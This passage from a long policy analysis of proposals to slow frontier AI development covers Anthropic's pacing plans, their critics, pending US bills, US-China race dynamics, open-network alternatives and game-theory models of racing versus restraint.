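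A second objection is harder to answer. An American statute does not bind a Chinese developer, so a common rule across countries again depends on every country agreeing. The record of such agreements is mixed. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control, but the plan failed within a year. In 1987 the Americans and the Soviets agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. A common rule within each country reduces the group that has to agree voluntarily from every developer to a few governments, but those governments still have to agree.

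### Sincere people under commercial pressure

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, four days before Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. He wrote that the two companies were racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that people under pressure to race have to cut corners. Leaving cost him shares in a company that is about to go public, so it is hard to dismiss his warning as marketing.

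Coxon did not accuse his colleagues of indifference. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes all the companies to underinvest in safety because they have too much to lose by falling behind.

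These accounts count against the idea that shared fear will hold developers back. In an interview with Time magazine, Coxon described an atmosphere of near-resignation, in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as they can. Some think there is a decent chance that the whole thing will spiral out of control. So researchers may know that their colleagues are afraid and conclude from this that nobody can do anything.

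Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work that underlies modern AI, quoted that interview a month later in an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He accepts that chief executives face real constraints from shareholders and rivals, but he rejects each company's conclusion that it must get there first because only it will behave morally. He also says that for years he told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would fix them, because he wanted to go on with work he loved.

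Whether staff should follow his advice is less clear. Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. If careful people leave, the companies lose some of those most likely to object to a dangerous decision, and researchers at other companies lose contacts they trust. But Amodei's "race to the top" depends on companies competing for scarce researchers, and a researcher who quits uses that scarcity to put even more pressure on them. Bengio has an interest here too, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit developing AI meant to be safe by design, and invites his readers to join that kind of work.

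Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that AI companies find it hard to slow down because of the payments they have committed to make. They cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic alone entered agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. Anthropic needs revenue or new investment to meet these payments, and investors have priced in fast progress. Money already spent on data centres does not create the same pressure, because it cannot be recovered and the company could in principle use the machines for safety research or to serve existing customers.

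A company can still choose caution within those limits. Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security around it, and said that no incident had forced the delay. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has followed these decisions closely, writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes does not.

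A two-month delay shows that companies have some room to hold back despite commercial pressure, but it is weak evidence of what they would do if holding back meant permanently losing their place at the frontier. A common rule would reduce the pressure, because investors could not respond to a slowdown by moving their money to a faster American rival. Some pressure would remain, since investors might still earn less from the industry as a whole than they had hoped.

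### Who should set the pace

Even if developers could overcome all this and agree on a safe speed, Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, would still object to their making the decision. In Karpf (2026), *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, he grants that Amodei is probably sincere and that his proposals sound appealing in the abstract. But Karpf thinks the proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them as soon as they get in its way. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public.

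Karpf's most concrete criticism is of the first step in Amodei's plan, the outside teams that Amodei calls embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because governments require it and back the requirement with heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

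The small size of the field adds to the problem. Benton was about to leave Anthropic for METR, which Amodei names as a possible evaluator. People who move between the two may understand a company's weak points better than outsiders would, but may also find it hard to be severe with former colleagues. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

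This is part of a wider charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A company can do this by asking for strict rules that it already meets, so that only its rivals have to spend money to comply. It can also ask for weak rules to prevent stronger ones. Karpf mainly accuses Amodei of asking for strict rules that burden his rivals. Amodei acknowledged in the September essay that his calls for regulation get him accused of capture.

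Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei was already asking for mandatory testing in June, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The better question is whether Anthropic would support a law that could stop it from doing something.

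In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a federal bill Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers put the company's business interests above its safety concerns. The draft leaked, and Politico published it on 16 October. It would have let outside evaluators certify themselves, without any standards or licences. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court, which would have had to weigh the harm that blocking it might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of letting the model go ahead. The bill would also have overridden several state laws on frontier AI, while giving the department no power to set stricter standards later.

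Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious executive branch, so a more sympathetic reading is that the company may want a judge between itself and an official who can shut it down. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants binding rules, because a government with the power to stop unsafe AI can also use it to punish a company that has annoyed it. But fear of misuse does not explain why the evaluators would have needed no qualifications. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language overriding state laws was not precise enough and that the company would revise it.

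Governments also have their own reasons to hurry. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a contest between the United States and China could weaken both regulation and safety practices. They quote the Trump administration's promise to remove regulatory barriers to winning. Letting governments decide is more legitimate, because voters can remove them, but it does not guarantee a slower pace.

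Some who object to company control want regulation above the national level. In October, about 400 scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international AI regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

### What the law might say

On 30 November Amodei published five principles for American legislation, and wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Even if Anthropic and most of its rivals operate safely, he argued, one defecting company is enough to put the public at risk. That is close to the argument against unanimous strategies. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the principles:

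1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or put one to use internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a commercial release, internal use or further training if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
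4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, for example through a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build its successors.
5. The law moderates the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

Unlike the leaked draft, the list would have the government license outside testers, and its blocking power would extend to internal use, which matters most for a take-off. Amodei now also wants a federal law mainly to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but still considers the standard Anthropic holds up to the industry "woefully inadequate".

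Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
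| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with pacing. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to stay within limits on the growth of capabilities or on the resources they put into new models. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft partly answers Karpf's objection about embedded evaluators. Government staff would probably earn even less than METR's and might be just as tempted by a job at the company, but the company could not send them away, and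 the Commerce Secretary could act on their findings.

As of 4 December 2026, none of the three was law. Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It had support from both parties, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Maloy. Congress had not moved quickly on AI bills earlier in the year either. Eleven got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

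Democrats take control of both chambers in January and say that AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass, so they would need enough Republican votes to override it. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful, because she thinks Republicans have seen that their inaction hurt them in the midterm elections. Either way, Democrats would have to build a majority slowly, as Yudkowsky described in 2008.

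### Stopping instead of slowing down

Some critics consider even a legally binding speed limit too permissive, because it relies on developers learning how to build superintelligence safely with a little more time. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed it. Yudkowsky, who once hoped a local strategy would work, has called since 2023 for governments to enforce a worldwide halt.

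Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon's resignation by announcing that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, Fortune reports. Some campaigners want less, such as Team Human, a public movement launched in the autumn of 2026, which is demanding an international agreement to slow AI down, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*.

A halt is easier to verify than a slowdown, but the countries and companies that obey it must give up much more. Each year, better chips and methods make the halt cheaper to break, and the reward for breaking it grows. Amodei rejects a stop or a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he does not want to give up its benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.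 People who favour a ban would object that he should not be the one to decide.

### A step towards law, or a way to put it off

Nearly everyone in this debate now says voluntary measures are not enough, but they disagree about how those measures affect the chances of getting a law.

Rosenbacke and colleagues see voluntary rules as a first step. They looked at fifty older ways of controlling powerful people and organisations, from referees to published accounts, and found that almost all began when one party adopted one rule without waiting for the others. Banking supervision, for example, started as an agreement among the banks and only later became binding by statute. They therefore ask developers to begin by publishing who can stop a system, who is responsible for letting it go ahead, and how long it takes to build a system compared with checking it. The next step would be a contract giving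 an outsider the power to stop the work, followed by a law. A developer could take the first step next week without slowing down, so it is easy to adopt but gains no time by itself.

Amodei takes the same view of Anthropic's voluntary actions. Karpf expects the opposite. Politicians may feel less need to send their own evaluators if a company can point to some already working in its building, and the company gets to shape what oversight means before anyone else does. Hashim feared that Anthropic's October draft would "slam" the window for legislation shut.

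Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves", but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

What a developer asks for in return can show whether its voluntary rule is a step toward binding law or a substitute for it. The rule is a step if the developer then supports laws that go further, and a substitute if the developer offers it in exchange for blocking state laws or freezing future standards. By this test, Anthropic's October draft was closer to a substitute, and its November principles are closer to a step. The change came after public criticism, which suggests that outsiders have to keep watching what developers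 ask for.

Even a good law may take effect too late. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into force. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. Hashim reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks full recursive self-improvement might come in 2027. If it does, those who trust the developers least will have to rely on the developers' restraint during the most dangerous period, with emergency orders as the only backstop.

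## The case against slowing down

Some opponents of a slowdown think the warnings about AI are exaggerated. Others accept the danger but expect a slowdown to do more harm than good. They fear that it would let China take the lead and make sick people wait longer for cures. Many also distrust the companies that would run it.

### A rival abroad

On 13 September, President Trump rejected the companies' call for a slower pace, a day after they made it. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He allowed for some regulation but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", as Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown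 or self-serving.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", but said that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security. So a person can share the fears behind *Pacing the Frontier* and still oppose any slowdown that China does not join.

Amodei concedes much of this in his September essay, where he limits any slowdown among democracies to the size of their lead over China. If American developers had a six-month lead and went at half speed while Chinese developers continued at full speed, the Americans would lose half a month of their lead every month, and the two sides would be level after a year. The Americans would have gained six months for safety work and used up their six-month lead.

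Amodei wants to protect that lead. In the same essay he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Beijing likened the plan to a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry called his warning about Chinese AI "fearmongering", according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The measures he asked for would give American developers room to slow down, but they antagonise China, whose agreement he needs for the last step of his plan.

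Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, hopes that Chinese developers will see the same problems and find it easy to agree on a mutual slowdown. But when the American companies made their announcements, Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was changing their mind in a similar way. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, had raised this objection in October 2025 against the call for a ban on superintelligence, noting that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a plan to build superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes this objection and tries to answer it.

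Chinese developers might have to slow down if American developers did. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. A developer that learns from the leader's models has less to learn when those models improve more slowly. But it can also catch up with few resources, so the Americans cannot count on keeping whatever lead they have.

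### What it would mean to come second

The case against slowing down depends largely on how bad it would be to come second. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leader can shape the rules and norms for AI, and that the Chinese Communist Party is the regime most able to use advanced AI to entrench authoritarian rule. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz goes further and calls Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025, *Against racing to AGI*).

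On the most extreme view, whoever controls AGI first gains a "decisive strategic advantage", an edge large enough to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first accept this view to show why racing looks attractive, then revise the payoffs. The payoff figures are invented, and only their order matters.

| Payoff to a state | Both hold back | It holds back, rival races | It races, rival holds back | Both race |
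|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise it | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

In the first row, racing has a higher value whatever the rival does. The revision lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because a race leaves less time for safety research and diplomacy. A race could also lead to war, since a country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack first.

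The revision also lowers the reward for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring lasting domination. If AI systems were ranked in numbered levels of capability, a state with level 30 might dominate one with level 15, but probably not one with level 29. The leader would need a large gap, and its rivals can keep the gap small by stealing its model or training their own on its answers. If desperate, they can sabotage or bomb its data centres. An intelligence explosion might widen the gap before anyone could respond, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the leader would then be more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state would dominate.

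Even the revised payoffs do not favour restraint by themselves. If its rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether it races or not, but if the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore the better choice unless the state is certain that its rival will hold back. The argument for restraint thus also depends on the claim that a state can influence what its rival does. A state that races persuades its rival to race too, while one that holds back can offer inspections and join in sanctions against cheats.

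Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that a true race to AGI had not begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. They worried that talk of a race could start one, a concern that applies to both Trump's and Amodei's remarks.

Roussel and colleagues give restraint a better chance by letting a catastrophe cost more than victory is worth. In their model, two states each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control and both states suffer. The model sets the value of a safe victory at 1 and measures the cost of losing control against it. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, the formulas give these results:

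- If the cost is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If it is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- If it is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

Trust makes a difference only in the middle range. Below it, even complete trust would not stop a race, and above it neither state needs trust. A milder defeat also helps, since the range's limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser still gets 30% of what the winner gets.

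The model also gives some support to people who worry about China. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both states pause or both race. If the harm from losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races, which raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader still does better by pausing than it would by racing, but this offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks a Chinese victory would be irreversible.

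A "pause" in this model is also more favorable than most real pauses, because it removes all risk of losing control and a state that pauses can still build superintelligence first. If the extra time made AI only somewhat safer, pausing would be worth less. The 15% risk comes from surveys of AI researchers and may be too high or too low.

In practice, the outcome depends on what political leaders believe about the risk. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, and cite polls, expert statements and the international safety summits that began in 2023. But Trump says the warnings are about "things that won't happen". A president who believes this puts the expected harm near zero and will race whatever the model's other settings are.

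To justify racing, its supporters would have to show that a lead of months can become lasting power before the loser catches up, and that the winner would still control its own AI. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he asks how a small lead in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also matter.

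Supporters of restraint also need to show that a country in second place could defend itself while it caught up, and that the extra time would reduce the danger enough to justify being vulnerable. A fast take-off would make both sides' fears more reasonable, since a small lead could grow quickly and the leader would have less time to notice that it was losing control.

### Lives and wealth

Amodei begins his essay asking for a slower pace with reasons to hurry. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. A delay of a year or two could determine whether people who are ill now survive.

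In 2017, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that almost 1% of the population dies each year, so even a small change in when superintelligence arrives could matter greatly to people alive today (*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*). More than 60 million people now die each year.

The same number helps us estimate how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe to be worthwhile. Suppose superintelligence would end all death as soon as it arrived, but losing control of it would kill everyone. Almost 1% of people would then die during a year's delay, so the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point, for example from 15% to below 14%. The required reduction would be smaller if superintelligence prevented fewer deaths, and larger if losing control of it killed fewer people.

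This calculation counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom points out that if future generations count equally, humanity's survival matters much more than getting the benefits a year earlier. He also mentions a reason to hurry on either view, which is that superintelligence might protect people from other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war, and every year without it leaves them exposed. This reason holds only if AI reduces those dangers, and a race between nuclear powers could increase them.

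Opponents of delay could still be right if slowing down barely improves safety. Safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and increasingly use them as assistants. If safety research can advance only as fast as AI itself, slowing AI down also slows safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that when AI develops twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to work with each generation of systems before a stronger one replaces it. Passing laws and negotiating treaties also take time, and better AI can speed them up only to a limited extent.

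The cost in wealth is harder to estimate. Karpf notes that Anthropic, as it prepares to sell shares, has been advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. That figure is a sales pitch to investors, but if even a small part of it is realistic, a year's delay would postpone a very large amount of income.

That loss might hurt poorer countries most. Nuclear treaties ask countries to give up weapons with little economic use, but in an AI pause, as Goertzel points out in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, the United States would be asking poorer countries to give up something that was making them better off. Yet Goertzel fears that these countries will suffer if AGI arrives before anyone has arranged to support people whose work it replaces. Rich countries may pay their citizens a basic income, but he asks who will pay one in the Central African Republic.

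### A closed circle

If developers rely on trust, they have to decide whom to trust. The established companies know one another's researchers and have a record that others can judge. A start-up has no such connections or record, so it may look like the kind of reckless outsider the agreement is meant to stop.

David Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own, and told them to stop asking for an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks also opposed an approval process for new models that would override product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm from defective products.

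A pact could shut competitors out even if its members did not intend to. If every company may improve its models only at the same limited rate, the company in third place can never become first. A start-up is worse off, because it has to improve faster than the leaders just to reach them. Anthropic was arguably winning when Amodei proposed limits, as Karpf notes, so it had the most to gain from keeping the ranking fixed. Customers would lose too, since companies that no longer fear being overtaken can charge more and decide who gets access.

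Limiting AGI development to a few companies makes it easier to keep safe, but it also concentrates power. The pact's designers could reduce this concentration by restricting only the most capable models, so that newcomers can catch up. They could also publish their safety methods and admit any company that follows the rules. But these measures would bring more developers to the frontier, which would increase the chances of a fatal mistake.

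Sacks would rather rely on product liability and market pressure. The European Union is moving in that direction and will treat software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026, so victims will be able to claim compensation without proving negligence. This gives companies a good reason to prevent harms they can afford to pay for, but much less reason to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt them many times over or leave nobody to sue. Product liability is also a poor fit for a take-off driven by models a company never sells.

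### Goertzel's open network

Ben Goertzel thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have each mistaken a single measure for a complete strategy. By his account, Anthropic wants the ability to slow down, while OpenAI wants to keep racing, put defence first and make sure the United States leads. His description of OpenAI has become less accurate since Altman endorsed a slower pace in September.

Goertzel argues, against Anthropic, that nobody could enforce a pause. Inspectors could verify a pause only if AGI needed huge training runs on computers that are easy to find. If AGI can run on ordinary machines scattered around the world, inspectors have nothing to inspect. He adds that Anthropic admits that arms-control systems took decades to build and that "we don't have that long".

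He argues against OpenAI that whoever holds a model can retrain it to remove its preference for defence, and that the user, who might be a military that wants to attack, decides what to do with it anyway. He expects any capability to spread to everyone within months, whichever country leads. He also thinks OpenAI's proposed federal evaluator would be ineffective because it could assess models but not block them.

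Goertzel proposes to build AGI on an open network that no company or government owns. His team's system, Hyperon, combines neural networks, explicit logical reasoning and programs that evolve through trial and error. It would run on many ordinary computers, coordinated through a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant controls. People could read the system's chains of reasoning and watch it improve, instead of guessing at its goals from its behaviour. Rules that limit even the majority's power would stop the richest participants from taking over.

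If the code is open, anyone can copy it and remove the safeguards. Goertzel replies that most of the intelligence would lie in the network's shared knowledge and its many cooperating agents, which a copy would lack. The network would keep improving as more people joined, so a breakaway copy would fall further behind.

He admits three weaknesses. An attacker might need an advantage in only one field. For example, he imagines terrorists using an AI a tenth as intelligent as the network to design a deadly virus. A determined state might also rebuild enough of the network for its own use. Finally, he has not worked out how to stop powerful participants from taking control of the network.

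Goertzel's argument against pausing has a fourth weakness. Frontier AI still depends on large data centres, and his team has yet to show that Hyperon can match it without them. Until someone does, inspectors could check those data centres during a pause. If Hyperon succeeds, Goertzel will have helped to make a pause impossible, rather than shown that it always was.

Ben Goertzel's advice has changed less than the industry has. In 2012, he and Joel Pitt hoped AGI would be developed before today's computing power existed. That power is now mostly in the hands of companies he criticises, so he is betting on a design that does not need it. He once wanted self-improvement to start slowly, but he now says that nobody knows how fast a take-off will be and that, at any speed, it will be safer if people can follow it.

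### What openness does to a race

Whether openness makes AI safer depends on what developers share. Bostrom separates several kinds, which affect a race differently.

| What developers share | Likely effect | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Research and code | More developers reach the frontier, so the leader finds it harder to pause | Dangerous near the end of a race, less so early on |
| Safety methods | Outsiders can find mistakes and contribute improvements | Good, if it does not reveal too much else |
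| Capabilities and forecasts | Society can prepare, but rivals may compete harder | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | Rivals have more reason to trust one another | Generally good |

His main worry about research and code is that openness narrows the gaps between developers, which takes away the margin a careful leader would need. Suppose the last piece of safety work takes six months and can begin only when the rest of an AI system is finished. A leader that is a year ahead can stop and do it, but one that is two months ahead will lose its place if it stops, perhaps to a less careful developer. The same applies to any safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable.

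Goertzel would share nearly everything at once, so his claim that copies are weak is crucial. Open code creates few serious competitors if a copy is useless outside the network, but if a copy works well enough alone, Bostrom's worry applies in full.

Supporters of openness also hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Elon Musk gave a similar reason for helping to found OpenAI, saying that if everyone has powerful AI, no small group can dominate. Bostrom agrees that openness makes a monopoly less likely in some circumstances, but he doubts that a balance among AIs would protect people. He points out that competition among humans did little to protect the other human species that once existed. Systems built from the same open code might also share a flaw and fail together.

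Openness about goals and the sharing of benefits can make restraint easier. A developer that expects to do well even if a rival reaches AGI first has less reason to cut corners. Bostrom suggests companies could encourage this by owning shares in one another or setting up joint research projects. For the same reason, he sees some value in a lasting commitment to share advanced AI.

A developer could publish its research now and stop sharing it when AGI is near, which would avoid most of the danger late in a race. But if it can stop sharing whenever it likes, nobody can rely on it to share AGI and so prevent a monopoly, which was one of the main reasons for openness.

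## Does self-interest favour racing or restraint?

Among developers that care only about their own interests, trust can help prevent a race only if each would choose to hold back once it felt sure its rivals were doing so. If they would, trust may be the only thing they lack.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, has a name for each case. Racing is the better choice in a prisoner's dilemma whatever the rival does, but in a stag hunt it is better only if the rival races too. (The name "stag hunt" comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them could leave and catch a hare.) These two tables show the payoff to one company, and its rival faces the same choice.

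| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

| Stag hunt | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ here only in what a company gets by racing while its rival holds back. In both games the companies get 3 each if they both hold back and 1 each if they both race, so an outsider who saw them racing and worse off for it could not tell which game they were in. A company that is certain its rival will hold back does better by racing in the prisoner's dilemma (4 against 3) but by holding back in the stag hunt (3 against 2). With these payoffs, holding back in the stag hunt is better once the company thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

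Trust alone can therefore solve a stag hunt but not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, something has to change the payoffs first, such as a fine or the fear of a shared disaster. Adding a $3 trillion accident to the payoffs in Worley's example turned it into a stag hunt.

A stag hunt can still end badly, because it has two equilibria, meaning outcomes where neither company can do better by changing only its own choice. In one both companies hold back, and in the other both race, each because the other does.

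The heads of the leading companies talk as if they were in a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from this exchange. The answers are weak evidence that the companies are in a stag hunt, though, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to pause and has an incentive to say that it would join them.

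Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states face a stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma". They start by assuming, as supporters of racing often do, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. If both are true, they argue, a race makes great-power war, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy more likely, so a state that wants to survive should prefer that nobody races.

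Developers may also fail to recognise what kind of game they are in when danger builds up slowly. In the game used for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two developers choose between safe and unsafe work in every round. In a single round, unsafe work earns a developer more whatever the other does, and two unsafe developers earn more (2 each) than two safe ones (1 each), so there is no dilemma. But unsafe work adds to a developer's risk of losing everything at the end. Over the whole race, two developers who always work safely can expect 59 each, and two who never do can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. If the risk is above about 13%, both would do better by always working safely.

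### Whether to start self-improvement

At the FAR.AI event in October 2026, participants disagreed about whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer, who works on game theory, built a small game to find out what the answer depends on. Two players each decide whether to start RSI. Starting is worth 1 to the player who does it and nothing to the other. It also does expected damage *h*, which both players suffer equally. Conitzer first assumes that if both start, the damage adds up to 2*h*.

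| Payoff to one player | Rival does not start | Rival starts |
|---|---|---|
| Do not start | 0 | −*h* |
| Start | 1 − *h* | 1 − 2*h* |

Starting adds 1 to a player's own payoff and subtracts *h* from both players' payoffs, so a player starts if *h* is below 1. When *h* is 0.25, both players start and both gain, with a payoff of 0.5 each. When *h* is 0.75, both still start but each gets −0.5, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When *h* is 1.5, a player loses by starting, so neither has a reason to. At all three values, a player's best choice is the same whatever the rival does, so trust makes no difference.

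Conitzer then assumes the opposite, that a second process adds no danger to the first. This would be true if RSI either always ends humanity, whoever begins it, or never does. A player whose rival has already started then adds no danger by starting too, so it will start. A player whose rival has not started will hold back if *h* is above 1, which makes the game a stag hunt. If *h* is 1.5, each player gets 0 if neither starts and −0.5 if both do, while a player who holds back alone gets −1.5.

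He thinks the truth probably lies between these extremes. He does not work out an intermediate case, but his game easily extends to one. In the middle row of this table, the second process does half as much additional damage as the first.

| Damage added by a second process | Both start and gain | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Neither starts, whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the first | *h* below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | never | above 1 |
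| Half as much | below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1 | 1 to 2 | above 2 |
| None | below 1 | never | above 1 | never |

A stag hunt requires *h* to be above 1, meaning that a developer with no rivals would not start. Trust can help only developers who already believe *h* is that high. It will not restrain a developer who regrets the harm to everyone else but still thinks the risk is worth taking for its own benefit.

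The table also shows that "somebody else will do it anyway" is a good argument if a second process adds little danger, but gets weaker as the added danger grows. Two companies running RSI might well be more dangerous than one, for instance if they make independent mistakes.

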